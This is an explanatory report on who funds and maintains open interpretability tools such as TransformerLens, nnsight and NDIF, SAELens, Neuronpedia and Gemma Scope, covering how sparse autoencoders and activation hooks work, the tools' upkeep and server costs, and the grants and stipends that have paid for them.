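# Who pays for open interpretability tools and shared research infrastructure

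## The shared tools and what it costs to keep them running

Open interpretability tools are the free software libraries, websites, computing services and files of trained weights that researchers use to study the inside of AI models. Developers design the training process for a large language model, but the model learns its abilities from data, and the result is billions of numbers whose workings even its makers mostly cannot explain. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. By the test in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), knowledge of a model counts as understanding only if it helps someone predict the model's behaviour, even on new inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling the model more precisely.

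The main tools are free to use, but someone paid for the time it took to write them, and repairs and servers still cost money. That money has come from philanthropic funds, the United States government, AI companies and, for a while in early 2024, one maintainer personally.

### One experiment, step by step

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to follow in full. It uses Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download those parameters. The researcher loads the model and enters the prompt "The truth is the".

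The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are the activations. The computer normally discards them once later steps have used them. To capture them, the researcher needs a hook, a point in the model's code where one can read or change activations as the model runs. Here the hook is inside layer 16, at a place where each number belongs to a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units.

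A first run can record the values at the hook. On the next run, the researcher sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The model's next word changes from "truth" to "lie".

Changing the numbers matters more than recording them. A recording might show that the three neurons are active whenever a text is about falsehood, but not whether the model uses them. Seeing the answer change after changing their values is evidence that the neurons affect the output. This evidence is weak because one prompt establishes very little about truth in language models, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the example only to compare two ways of writing the code. The change takes six lines with the standard hooks of PyTorch, a common software framework for neural networks, and three with their own library, nnsight.

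### Where each tool comes in

The libraries are more useful when the researcher moves to a different model than when they only save three lines. The part that carries the hook is called `down_proj` in Llama's code, while the corresponding part in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, is called `c_proj`. Other model families differ in more than names. A library that exposes activations handles these differences for the researcher. TransformerLens can load more than 9,000 open models from over 50 architecture families, and its users can store, edit, remove or replace any internal activation. nnsight does similar work for any PyTorch network, including those that aren't language models.

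With either library the researcher still has to know which three neurons to change, and that is the hard part. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, so a list of active neurons is a poor guide to what a model is computing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt at a better list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it in two steps:

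$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first step, the encoder, turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, in which the function $\sigma$ sets nearly every entry to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the few entries that are left. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, and these directions are the features. (Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latents", because a direction that an autoencoder finds may or may not match a concept that the model uses.) Training minimises

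$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, the second counts the non-zero entries, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for a shorter list. The hope is that a person can put a name to most features when so few are active at a time. Often that works. Lieberum and colleagues also warn that the field has no agreed measure of whether an autoencoder is any good.

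A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing activations, it imitates the computation in one part of the model by learning to predict that part's output from its input. SAELens is a library for training and using autoencoders. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the work of Decode, the organisation that also runs the website Neuronpedia.

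Training produces thousands or millions of unlabeled features. To work out what a feature means, researchers can use its dashboard, a web page that shows the texts that activate the feature most strongly and the words it promotes in the model's output. Neuronpedia hosts these dashboards for dozens of sets of autoencoders and other tools, and lets users test a feature on their own text. One feature shown in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) activates on "Nigerian Prince", "defrauding" and "spot a scam", so a reader can guess its meaning in a second or two.

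Once a feature has a label, a researcher can repeat the truth-and-lie experiment using that feature instead of the three neurons. Google DeepMind illustrates this with pirate features. By default, the model answers that, as a language model, it has no feelings or personal preferences, but with the pirate features turned up, it answers that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure.

The other tools exist because models are large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, so it needs more than a dozen of the 80-gigabyte processors that well-equipped laboratories use. Their solution is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service that keeps large models loaded on shared machines. Researchers can run an experiment there by adding `remote=True` to their existing nnsight code. Most laboratories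 also can't train autoencoders for every layer of a model, but they can use a ready-made set such as Gemma Scope.

These tools depend on one another. Google's instructions for *Gemma Scope 2* use SAELens to load the autoencoders, and Neuronpedia hosts the dashboards for them. Chanin and colleagues reported that in January 2026 Neuronpedia was running several of its models, including Gemma 3, on nnsight. If one tool's maintainer stopped work, users of the others would probably notice soon.

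### Four kinds of cost

| Cost | When it falls due | What one more user does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first version | Once | Nothing to the total; the cost per user falls |
| Upkeep (bugs, new models, users' questions) | As long as the tool is in use | Adds a little work, or removes some if the user contributes code |
| Running servers | Every month | Lowers the cost per user while there is spare capacity; after that, raises the total |
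| Training and storing large artefacts | Once for each new family of models | Almost nothing to the total; the cost per user falls |

The first version of a shared tool can be cheap to build. In 2023 Austin Chen gave Neuronpedia $2,500 as a regrantor, someone who makes grants at their own discretion from a budget provided by a funding platform. Chen guessed that the three or four weeks of engineering behind the site would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. That version was a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Its creator, Johnny Lin, retired the game in early 2024 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*) and rebuilt the site around what researchers wanted, which added a second round of development costs.

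The cost of upkeep is harder to estimate, because most of it is one or two people's time. The best breakdown is in Lin's early 2024 funding request for Neuronpedia, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Lin asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year. The monthly budget was $3,000 to $5,000 for servers and databases, $3,000 for contractors, and $5,000 to $7,000 for Lin's living costs. Taxes would take about $90,000 over the year. Servers and databases therefore made up at most a quarter of the budget, and nearly all the rest paid for labour. Lin was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the coding, design, bug fixing, correspondence and grant-seeking alone. Lin later closed the request as outdated, and its proportions date from when the site studied GPT-2 Small, a model small enough to run, though not well, on ordinary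 processors. Even GPT2-XL, the next model Lin wanted, needed a GPU, which Lin described as getting "expensive super fast".

Shared tools need ongoing work because new models keep coming out. In August 2026 Neuronpedia published the engine that now runs all its models. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes the work involved, which included defining 34 standard hook points that have to mean the same thing in every architecture and checking more than 50 models against other engines. The checks, which Lin intends to repeat periodically, revealed incorrect outputs in several of the other engines. This is a good reason to pay for upkeep, because a neglected tool may keep running and produce wrong numbers that nobody notices. Lin built the engine with AI assistance, and coding agents have presumably made first versions and routine fixes cheaper than they were in 2023, but someone still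 has to decide what counts as correct.

Company releases add to the upkeep. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. Almost six weeks later, Chanin and colleagues reported that the weights were final but that Neuronpedia was still uploading dashboards and labels for a collection of more than 64 million features across ten models, and hoped to finish by mid-February.

Server costs depend on how many people can share a machine. If ten groups each load their own copy of that 530-billion-parameter model, they need ten terabytes of GPU memory between them. Most of it sits idle between experiments, and a single experiment may need the model for only a fraction of a second. NDIF therefore keeps one copy of each model in memory and runs everyone's experiments on it. This also saves time. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the time to load a model on the user's own machine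 grew almost in proportion to the model's size, whereas on NDIF it was negligible. Sending an experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, but NDIF was still faster for models with three billion parameters or more.

Large artefacts cost far more. To make the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The activations from a single location in one layer of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 filled about 100 tebibytes. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than computing them again. Few university groups could do either. The spending also has to be repeated for new models, because an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2's activations does not fit Gemma 3. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind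 stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

### Public goods, and who pays for them

One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and excluding people from it is either difficult or not intended. Free code fully meets both conditions. A thousand people can install TransformerLens without slowing it down for anyone, and its makers don't want to keep people out. The same is true of published weights and data. Gemma Scope's licence allows free reuse with attribution, and Decode publishes Neuronpedia's code and more than four terabytes of data under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Anyone can set up a private copy of the site, so the code and data would remain available if Decode closed, but a copy without upkeep would soon fall behind the newest models.

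Shared GPU time is free to the user but fails the first condition, because a processor running one experiment is not available for the next. Reading a finished dashboard on Neuronpedia takes almost nothing from other readers, but testing a feature on new text occupies a GPU, and Neuronpedia limits how much each visitor can run. Lin's post on the new engine lists higher limits and larger models among the gains from its speed, which suggests that capacity had been short. NDIF is stricter than Neuronpedia on the second condition. The nnsight code is available worldwide, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computing is for research and educational users who have an account and an American affiliation or collaborator.

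The distinction affects who might pay. Free code brings in no revenue from its users, and each of them can wait for somebody else to fund it, whereas an operator could at least charge for GPU time by the hour. Philanthropic funding comes from grant-makers such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), smaller funds and individual regrantors. Government funding comes from the US National Science Foundation, whose award supports nnsight and NDIF. AI companies contribute mainly by producing code, trained weights or data at their own expense and releasing them for free use.

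Few of the projects have only one of the three kinds of funder. *NNsight and NDIF* acknowledges the government award first, then support for particular authors from Open Philanthropy and Manifund, a regranting platform. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic as a supporter alongside charitable funds.

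## TransformerLens: a library maintained on individual stipends

The public record of who paid for TransformerLens consists of one research grant to the library's creator and a few stipends for a later maintainer. It lists no funding for some periods.

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He modelled much of it on Garcon, the Anthropic interpretability team's internal tool for reading and changing the activations of large models. Anthropic described Garcon publicly in 2021 but does not appear to have released the code. Anthropic therefore paid for design work that the public library later drew on.

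It is less clear who paid for the rebuilding. Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant for Nanda's independent interpretability research, but its notice of the grant does not mention TransformerLens. A grant like this pays for a person's time, and some of that time may well have gone into the library, but the grant is weak evidence that any funder meant to pay for a shared tool.

### Meyer's stipends

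A later grant had a clearer purpose. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that mainly supported individuals, awarded $50,000 to Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to build and improve open-source interpretability tools. The amount and date come from the fund's payout report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. Some lists put the grant in April 2023, but the fund's account of its grants up to the end of that month, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), includes none to Meyer.

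The stipend paid about $8,300 a month for six months' work. The month it awarded this stipend, the fund also gave $48,084 to one person for six months of learning and research in mechanistic interpretability, and $70,000 to another for six months of study before moving into the field. Supporting a toolmaker cost the fund about as much as supporting one new researcher, although a better library can help every researcher who uses it.

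This follows from how the fund set its stipends. Bergal and colleagues say the fund commonly estimated what an applicant would earn for similar work in industry and offered roughly 70% of it. If the fund did this for Meyer (nothing confirms that it did), it was assuming an industry salary of about $143,000 a year. The expected number of users might affect whether the fund made a grant, but hardly its size. Grantees also lacked the health insurance, office space and security that employers usually provide. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees to cover such costs.

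Meyer took charge of TransformerLens at the start of April 2024, after this stipend had begun. Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that Joseph Bloom, the developer of SAELens, had suggested the role a few days earlier. Meyer took it on part time and hoped to work on the library full time for at least the next year.

Volunteers had submitted fixes and new features as pull requests, proposed changes that a maintainer has to review before they enter the library, and many had waited a long time for an answer. Within a month Meyer had dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 people. The volunteers had already done that work unpaid, but the project had lacked someone with the time and authority to review it. Contributors who each fix one problem can't easily fill that role. After the first month, the separate list of reported bugs and requests was still full. Meyer also removed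 some newly added code for sparse autoencoders and directed its users to SAELens, which left less code to maintain.

Secondary lists of the fund's grants include another $90,000 for Meyer, for a year as primary maintainer from April 2024. The date and purpose match Meyer's hopes, but the grant is missing from the table that Zhang and colleagues published, which includes other awards from that month. The omission doesn't rule the grant out, because their report officially stopped at the end of March and 13 grantees had asked the fund not to report on them publicly. Still, the $90,000 is less certain than the $50,000.

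By the time of that report, the fund had also decided to be stricter about mechanistic interpretability, because it thought the field could now find money and jobs more easily elsewhere. That reasoning makes sense for research posts but less sense for maintenance, since each additional researcher funded by someone else is another potential user of the library, and none of that money goes to its maintainer. The fund no longer takes applications, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

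### Why every new model meant new work

The library's main problem was its design, so reviewing pull requests faster could not solve it. Most open-weight models are available through Hugging Face, a company that hosts them and publishes the standard code for running them. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens took the trained weights from Hugging Face but ran them with their own implementation of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Developers had to fit each new architecture into this shared implementation, called HookedTransformer.

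Because the hooks were in the same places and had the same names in every model, a researcher could write an analysis for one model and run it on another by changing the model's name. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* describes this as the benefit of the design and gives as its drawback that code that has to cover many slightly different models is hard to read. It advises newcomers to start with a separate, cleaner implementation of GPT-2.

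The larger cost was labour. To add an architecture, someone had to find out how it differed from those the library already covered and rewrite its forward pass, the calculations that turn input text into a prediction. Then they had to check that the rewritten model produced the same logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) as the Hugging Face version. If they missed a small mistake, a researcher could spend weeks studying a network that differed from the one everyone else was using.

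Model families still needed work after they were added to the library. TransformerLens' *Releases* records that version 2.15.0 repaired compatibility with Llama 3.3 70B and that version 2.15.1 fixed the library's handling of Llama's rotary position embedding, which the model uses to track word order. Llama models were also hard to test because even the smallest had seven billion parameters, too many to load after every code change. In 2024 Meyer considered testing with a tiny Llama with random weights, which could at least show whether the code still behaved consistently.

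Meyer spoke to around a dozen users that spring, and missing models were one of their most common complaints. Several remedies were under discussion. The library could accept plug-ins, so that other people could publish support for new models. It could split its configuration into parts that models could share. Or it could stop rewriting models and put a general wrapper around the Hugging Face versions. Meyer expected none of these ideas to be the answer, but the project eventually built the wrapper.

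### The 2025 appeal

By the middle of 2025 Meyer had a proof of concept for the wrapper, called TransformerBridge, and needed money to finish it. The Manifund appeal was for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for a contributor Meyer was mentoring. Meyer's pay of $5,000 a month would be well below the 2023 stipend, although the appeal does not specify the weekly hours. If donations reached the full goal of $30,000, Meyer could keep managing the library until the end of the year.

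Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and then supplied the $13,000. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* shows that the money came from Nanda's budget as a regrantor, not from Nanda personally or from Google DeepMind, where Nanda was by then leading the mechanistic interpretability team. Manifund gave each of its regrantors at least $100,000 for 2025. In a comment on the appeal, Nanda argued that open-source tools speed up research outside the big organisations, and mentioned having often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to solve.

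Nanda declared a conflict of interest in the same comment. Nanda had created TransformerLens but had not been involved in it for some time, and several of Nanda's projects stood to benefit from the new version. Nanda called that a side effect of helping the whole field and said there was no financial gain.

I think the conflict of interest is a weak reason to doubt the grant if the alternative is a funder with no connection to the library.

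A funder without Nanda's history with the library would have needed longer to judge whether rewriting its internals was worth paying for, and regranting exists to use the knowledge of people like him. The weakness is that the upkeep of a tool used across the field depended on its creator happening to control a charitable budget. Two regrantors without that history contributed much less. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows about $3,000 from Ryan Kidd and $2,000 from Austin Chen, out of a total of roughly $18,000.

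Nanda paid exactly the $13,000 minimum set in Meyer's appeal. The budget probably did not limit the amount, since Nanda had given $60,000 a month earlier to a fellowship for people who blog about AI.

Comments on the appeal also give the best public evidence of how many people relied on the library. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali counted more than 500 public GitHub repositories that depended on it, including some from Meta's research arm, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Decode. Callum McDougall called it invaluable to the creation of ARENA, a training course for technical work in AI safety. Both were supporting a request for money, and Ali's count may include abandoned coursework as well as active research, while leaving out all private code. Meyer's $5,000 a month works out at no more than $10 a month for each public repository that used the library, and none of the organisations Ali named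 is among the known funders of its upkeep.

In a later update, Meyer reported that a test version of TransformerLens 3 was out and that full-time development was funded until the end of the year, but did not say where the rest of the money had come from. Funders have documented about $68,000 in upkeep grants between August 2023 and the end of 2025. Adding the less certain $90,000 brings the total to $158,000, or around $5,400 a month.

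### Version 3.0 and a new maintainer

The finished version came out in April 2026, under a different maintainer. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes adding new models as the biggest difficulty with the earlier versions. Model support had lagged behind the field, and requests for particular models kept accumulating.

TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's own code and attaches hooks to it through an adapter. The adapter matches the parts of an architecture to a short list of standard components, such as attention and normalisation, and gives their hooks the same names in every model. Researchers can then ignore naming differences such as `down_proj` and `c_proj`. Developers write one adapter for each architecture and no longer have to maintain a second copy of its calculations.

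| | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | About two dozen families at release in 2024 | 48 |
| Models | About 200, by Meyer's count in 2025 | 9,000 |
| Work to add an architecture | Rewrite its calculations, then check them against the original | Write an adapter, then check it against the original |

The rise from 200 models to 9,000 makes the change look larger than it was, because many models share an architecture and a single adapter covers about 190 of them on average. A model that loads has not necessarily been tested, and the project keeps a separate record of which models it has verified end to end. The number of architectures roughly doubled, which is probably a better measure of what the developers added. The lasting saving should come from the last row of the table, because new architectures will keep appearing.

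The change also created work. HookedTransformer used to alter a model's weights while loading them, in ways that make some analyses easier. One alteration concerned normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. The step ends by multiplying the rescaled activations $\hat{x}$ by learned values $\gamma$ and adding others, $\beta$. The next layer then applies its weights $W$ and adds $b$. HookedTransformer moved the learned values into that next layer:

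$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\hat{x} + (W\beta + b)$$

Both sides give the same result, but the layer receives $\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta$ on the left and $\hat{x}$ on the right. TransformerBridge leaves the published weights unchanged, so anyone who repeats an old experiment with it may get different activations, even though nothing is broken, unless they turn on a compatibility mode. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour.

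Until version 4, the maintainers have to support the old system alongside the new one. Larson points out that even keeping the old hook names working has "a real maintenance cost". TransformerLens' *Contributing* says that the developers have set aside HookedTransformer's acceptance tests, which check that the library as a whole does what users expect, because the tests interfere with each other. Changes to the old system's internals therefore go in "essentially untested at the acceptance level", and research code from before the bridge was written for that system. At release, the new system lacked the old options for spreading a model over several GPUs, and its support for Mamba, a non-transformer design, was a rough first attempt.

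Larson hoped to hand part of the work to AI, and in April 2026 a tool was in development that would have Claude draft an adapter from an architecture's Hugging Face identifier for a contributor to complete. Larson's longer-term aim was to automate adapters altogether. The job suits a coding model because the project already has automated tests that compare an adapter's outputs with the original model's. But a mislabeled hook may not change the output, so someone who understands the architecture would still have to check what each hook measures.

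Jonah Larson had spent a decade developing enterprise software and other tools, and knew Meyer from a previous job. Larson began contributing to TransformerLens in autumn 2025 and became primary maintainer in February 2026, when, by Larson's account, Meyer needed to step back. The announcement gives no reason. The last funding Meyer reported ran only to the end of 2025, so money may have played a part, but no source confirms this. Meyer kept helping with the release, and the project lists both as maintainers. The library was fortunate to find both successors, each through a personal contact. Bloom approached Meyer, and Meyer introduced Larson to the project.

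No public source shows who pays Larson. The announcement of version 3.0 mentions neither a grant nor an employer for the work, and Manifund's list of regrants, which runs to June 2026, contains nothing for TransformerLens after August 2025. Larson could have a private grant or be doing the work unpaid. People who build on the library therefore can't judge how long the present arrangement can last.

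## SAELens and Neuronpedia: a small non-profit on grants

Decode Research runs both SAELens and Neuronpedia, which gives donors an organisation to fund. TransformerLens seems to lack one. At least six funders have supported Decode Research or its founders since 2023, and Neuronpedia lists most of them but not the amounts they gave.

Decode's early team was Johnny Lin, who wrote Neuronpedia; Joseph Bloom, who wrote SAELens; and Curt Tigges, another researcher. Decode takes donations through Ashgro Inc, a fiscal sponsor, which is a charity that receives and administers money for projects without charitable status of their own. This spares the tiny team a lot of paperwork but makes the money harder to trace, because a US sponsor's public tax return covers the whole organization and its projects normally don't file their own.

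### From an autoencoder to a dashboard

SAELens and Neuronpedia handle consecutive stages of the same job. To help a researcher learn what one layer of a model represents, SAELens runs text through the model, collects the activations at a hook in that layer and trains a sparse autoencoder on them. Other people can then load the saved weights with SAELens instead of repeating the training.

Making the dashboards requires running the autoencoder over a large body of text and saving the passages on which each feature was most active. Each dashboard also gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active. A language model can then read the passages and propose a label. Bloom's first set of autoencoders covered only GPT-2 Small and still produced about 295,000 dashboards. Research groups could generate these themselves, but each would have to pay for the same computation and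 find somewhere to store the results. In the 2024 appeal, Lin compared Neuronpedia with the shared databases of genes and proteins that biomedical researchers use.

Neuronpedia also runs models live, which is how its users steer them. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction $d_i$ to the activations $x$ while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The user chooses the strength $\alpha$. Since March 2024, researchers' programs have been able to make the same requests through an API, which Neuronpedia describes as the first for interpretability. Researchers can therefore look up thousands of features in an experiment without opening a web page.

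### Who looks after SAELens

*Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a funding request from late 2024 by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, lists Bloom as the author of SAELens, a co-founder of Decode and a former maintainer of TransformerLens. Bloom no longer works on any of them full time. According to his profile, *Joseph Bloom*, he now runs the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The profile gives no date for the move. By 2025 Neel Nanda was calling Tigges the main person at Decode with a research background, so Bloom had probably stepped back by then.

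Nanda wrote on the Manifund page for *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* that Tigges had also decided to leave. That left Lin, a former Apple engineer whom Nanda rated very highly, without a researcher to work with. Nanda asked David Chanin to apply for funding to get involved, then funded the whole application from his regranting budget.

The amount was $6,800, according to Manifund's list of Nanda's grants. That would have lasted about six weeks at the $5,000 a month Meyer had asked for to maintain TransformerLens. The grant's title also covers other Decode projects. It seems to be the only grant of known size that names SAELens. Chanin may have asked for very little, but the same budget had earlier provided about eight times as much, $55,000, for four to six months of one person's research on improving sparse autoencoders.

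Nanda's insistence on a researcher makes sense because of a problem called feature absorption, which Chanin had studied with other researchers, with Bloom as a mentor. It comes from the penalty of $\lambda$ that training charges for every active feature. Imagine that one direction, $a$, stands for "starts with S" and another, $b$, stands for whatever else is particular to the word "short". The autoencoder can rebuild the activations for "short" by switching on both features, or it can learn a single merged direction, $a + b$, for that word:

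$$\|x-(a+b)\|_2^2 + 2\lambda \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|x-(a+b)\|_2^2 + \lambda$$

Both versions have the same reconstruction error, but the merged one has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with S" feature then stops responding to "short". Its dashboard still shows a convincing list of words beginning with S, with no sign that "short" is missing. Clarke and colleagues call this an undesirable "gerrymandering" of information.

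An engineer who judged the library only by its training scores would consider the merged version an improvement. Deciding which training methods SAELens should offer and which results to be suspicious of takes research experience as well as coding. Chanin has been active in this role. Neuronpedia had about 35 sets of autoencoders and other tools in late 2026, and five were credited to Chanin alone, including those for the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models.

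Decode Research's page on the code-hosting site GitHub showed about 1,000 stars and 196 copies of SAELens in late 2025. Stars are bookmarks that take no effort to add, so they are poor evidence of use. Google DeepMind built its loading instructions for Gemma Scope 2 around SAELens, which is better evidence. The $6,800 grant looks odd in that light, because the company spent heavily on training the weights and the head of its interpretability team then directed only a small charitable grant to the library that loads them. Google DeepMind may also help in ways that are not public, such as staff time.

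The British government now pays the salary of Bloom, who wrote SAELens, though nothing public suggests that his job includes maintaining it. Charitable programmes had helped to train him. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* lists the founding of Decode among the results of one cohort of MATS, a fellowship for new AI safety researchers. People who build free tools well attract employers who can offer a salary, and a grant of a few thousand dollars won't keep them from leaving.

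### The first grants and the lapse of February 2024

Lin built the first version of Neuronpedia before asking anyone for money. In July 2023, Austin Chen gave Lin $2,500 as a retroactive grant, a payment for work already done. This suited Chen, who could judge a finished website better than a research plan. In a comment on Neuronpedia's Manifund page, Chen praised the engineering and Lin's record of releasing apps, but had little sense of whether the site would be useful for technical AI safety. Another commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, liked the game and asked why the network couldn't write the explanations itself.

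The game's players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. By March 2025, though, the site held over 50 million explanations, far more than players could have written. Chen later called the grant one of his "most prescient", and in a sense it was, although the idea it paid for was abandoned within a year. Lin's interest in the problem lasted, as did the software for storing and displaying features.

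The next grant was ten times as large. When a commenter congratulated Lin on a grant from "EV", Lin replied that it reduced the amount still needed by $25,000. EV was most likely Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, name Effective Ventures as the fiscal sponsor of the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lin described the project's money that year as a three-month grant from an effective altruism fund. The initials also fit Emergent Ventures, an unrelated programme that gives quick grants to individuals, but it is not an effective altruism fund. If EV was Effective Ventures, the $25,000 may have come from the Long-Term Future Fund or another fund it housed.

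By 9 February 2024 Lin had spent all of it and was paying for the site personally. The two known grants total $27,500, or about $3,900 a month since July. Servers alone would cost roughly that much in Lin's next budget, so little can have been left for a salary even before the money ran out.

The lapse came just as the site was becoming useful to researchers. Lin had recently dropped the game on Bloom's advice and loaded Bloom's dashboards. If Lin had run out of savings or patience, the site would have gone offline, and nobody outside the project could have restarted it because the code was still private.

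Lin had applied for new funding a few days earlier, to the Long-Term Future Fund and to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a company programme for outside safety research. Manifund's *Johnny Lin* includes a later update from Lin that the Long-Term Future Fund had awarded a grant, without an amount or date. The programming interface came out in March, so Lin either kept building while waiting for the money or got it quickly. It is unclear whether OpenAI paid anything. Lin thanked its Superalignment team a year later, but that may have been for the team's code and data, which the site had used from the start.

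The same application might well have failed if Neuronpedia's money had run out five months sooner. Zhang and colleagues write that a shortage of cash had pushed the Long-Term Future Fund's standard for grants to a peak around September 2023, and that by the following spring the standard had returned to about its early 2023 level.

### What $250,000 a year would have bought

Lin's budget, published in February 2024, is dated February 2023 to February 2024. The intended dates must be February 2024 to February 2025, since Lin was requesting money for future spending. The annual amounts and shares in this table are calculated from Lin's figures.

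| Item | Lin's figure | Over a year | Share of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, federal and local taxes | $90,000 a year | $90,000 | 36% |
| Servers and databases | $3,000 to $5,000 a month | $36,000 to $60,000 | 14% to 24% |
| Contractors, perhaps an intern | $3,000 a month | $36,000 | 14% |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000 to $7,000 a month | $60,000 to $84,000 | 24% to 34% |

Lin described the living costs as whatever remained after the other budget items. If servers cost $3,000 a month, about $7,300 would be left for rent, insurance and everything else, but that would fall to about $5,300 if servers cost $5,000. Lin was trying to attract more users, but any extra computing they required would reduce the money Lin had to live on.

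Taxes are the largest item in the budget, at $90,000. That looks too high, since the tax on an income that left Lin $5,000 to $7,000 a month would probably have been less than half as much. A single employee in California would pay about $90,000 on a salary of $250,000, so Lin seems to have treated the whole grant as personal income, including the part meant for servers and contractors. A self-employed person can normally deduct such costs. If a charity holds the grant, it pays no income tax on the money, and only the salary is taxable. The tax saving alone should have made Neuronpedia cheaper to fund under Ashgro's sponsorship, even after the sponsor's fee.

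Lin called $250,000 close to the minimum for keeping the site running, and warned that any less would leave no cushion for adding large amounts of data. Lin would have liked $500,000, with the difference going mostly to contractors who could build features in parallel.

### The funders since 2024

By late 2024 Decode had far more money than Lin had started with. Clarke and colleagues disclosed in their request that projects connected with Bloom through Decode and Neuronpedia had received more than $500,000 in total.

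The largest single amount on the public record is $133,000. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists it as general support for Decode from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funded that round. The six evaluators on the main track recommended $86,000, and those on the specialised freedom and fairness tracks recommended nothing. The other $47,000 came from averaging the judgements of all twelve evaluators. The fund warned that some recommended grants might not be paid, but Lin thanked it by name in March 2025, so this one presumably was. The $133,000 was enough for about six months of Lin's one-person budget.

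With the two 2023 grants, that makes $160,500. Even if Bloom's total included all of it, about $340,000 must have come from somewhere else. The Long-Term Future Fund probably gave much of this. A separate grant to produce dashboards for Gemma Scope may account for some more, although the team expected to spend it entirely on computing, according to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*.

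In Lin's budget, one person's living costs and taxes came to at least $150,000 a year. Decode now had three people, so at that rate they would have spent $450,000 of the half million dollars in a year, before renting any servers. Nobody has published what they were actually paid, and sponsorship should have lowered the tax.

| Period | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Austin Chen, through Manifund | $2,500 |
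| Summer 2023 | "EV", probably Effective Ventures | $25,000 |
| From 9 February 2024 | Johnny Lin | Not stated |
| 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | Not stated |
| Late 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $133,000 recommended |
| By March 2025 | AISTOF | Not stated |
| 2025 | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | $6,800 |
| By late 2026 | Open Philanthropy | Not stated |
| By late 2026 | Anthropic | Not stated |

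In March 2025, Lin thanked the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment team. Neuronpedia's home page had a slightly different list in late 2026: Decode itself, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic, Manifund "and others".

That list gives little assurance that Decode has a large current funder. Decode can't be its own funder, and the Long-Term Future Fund has closed. Manifund's known general contributions, $2,500 and $6,800, would not have covered one month of the 2024 budget. Open Philanthropy appears under the name it dropped in late 2025, which suggests that the grant, or at least the list, is more than a year old. If Decode does have a large current funder, it is most likely AISTOF, Anthropic or Open Philanthropy under its new name, but the home page doesn't show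 which. Anthropic has also published several tools through the site, and its support may be that work, or computing, instead of cash.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the largest funder with a published amount, is no longer on the list and seems to have funded Decode only once. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports recommendations worth $34.33 million, up from $19.01 million the year before, but does not name Decode as a recipient. Decode may not have applied, and the announcement says it covers most of the recommendations, not all of them.

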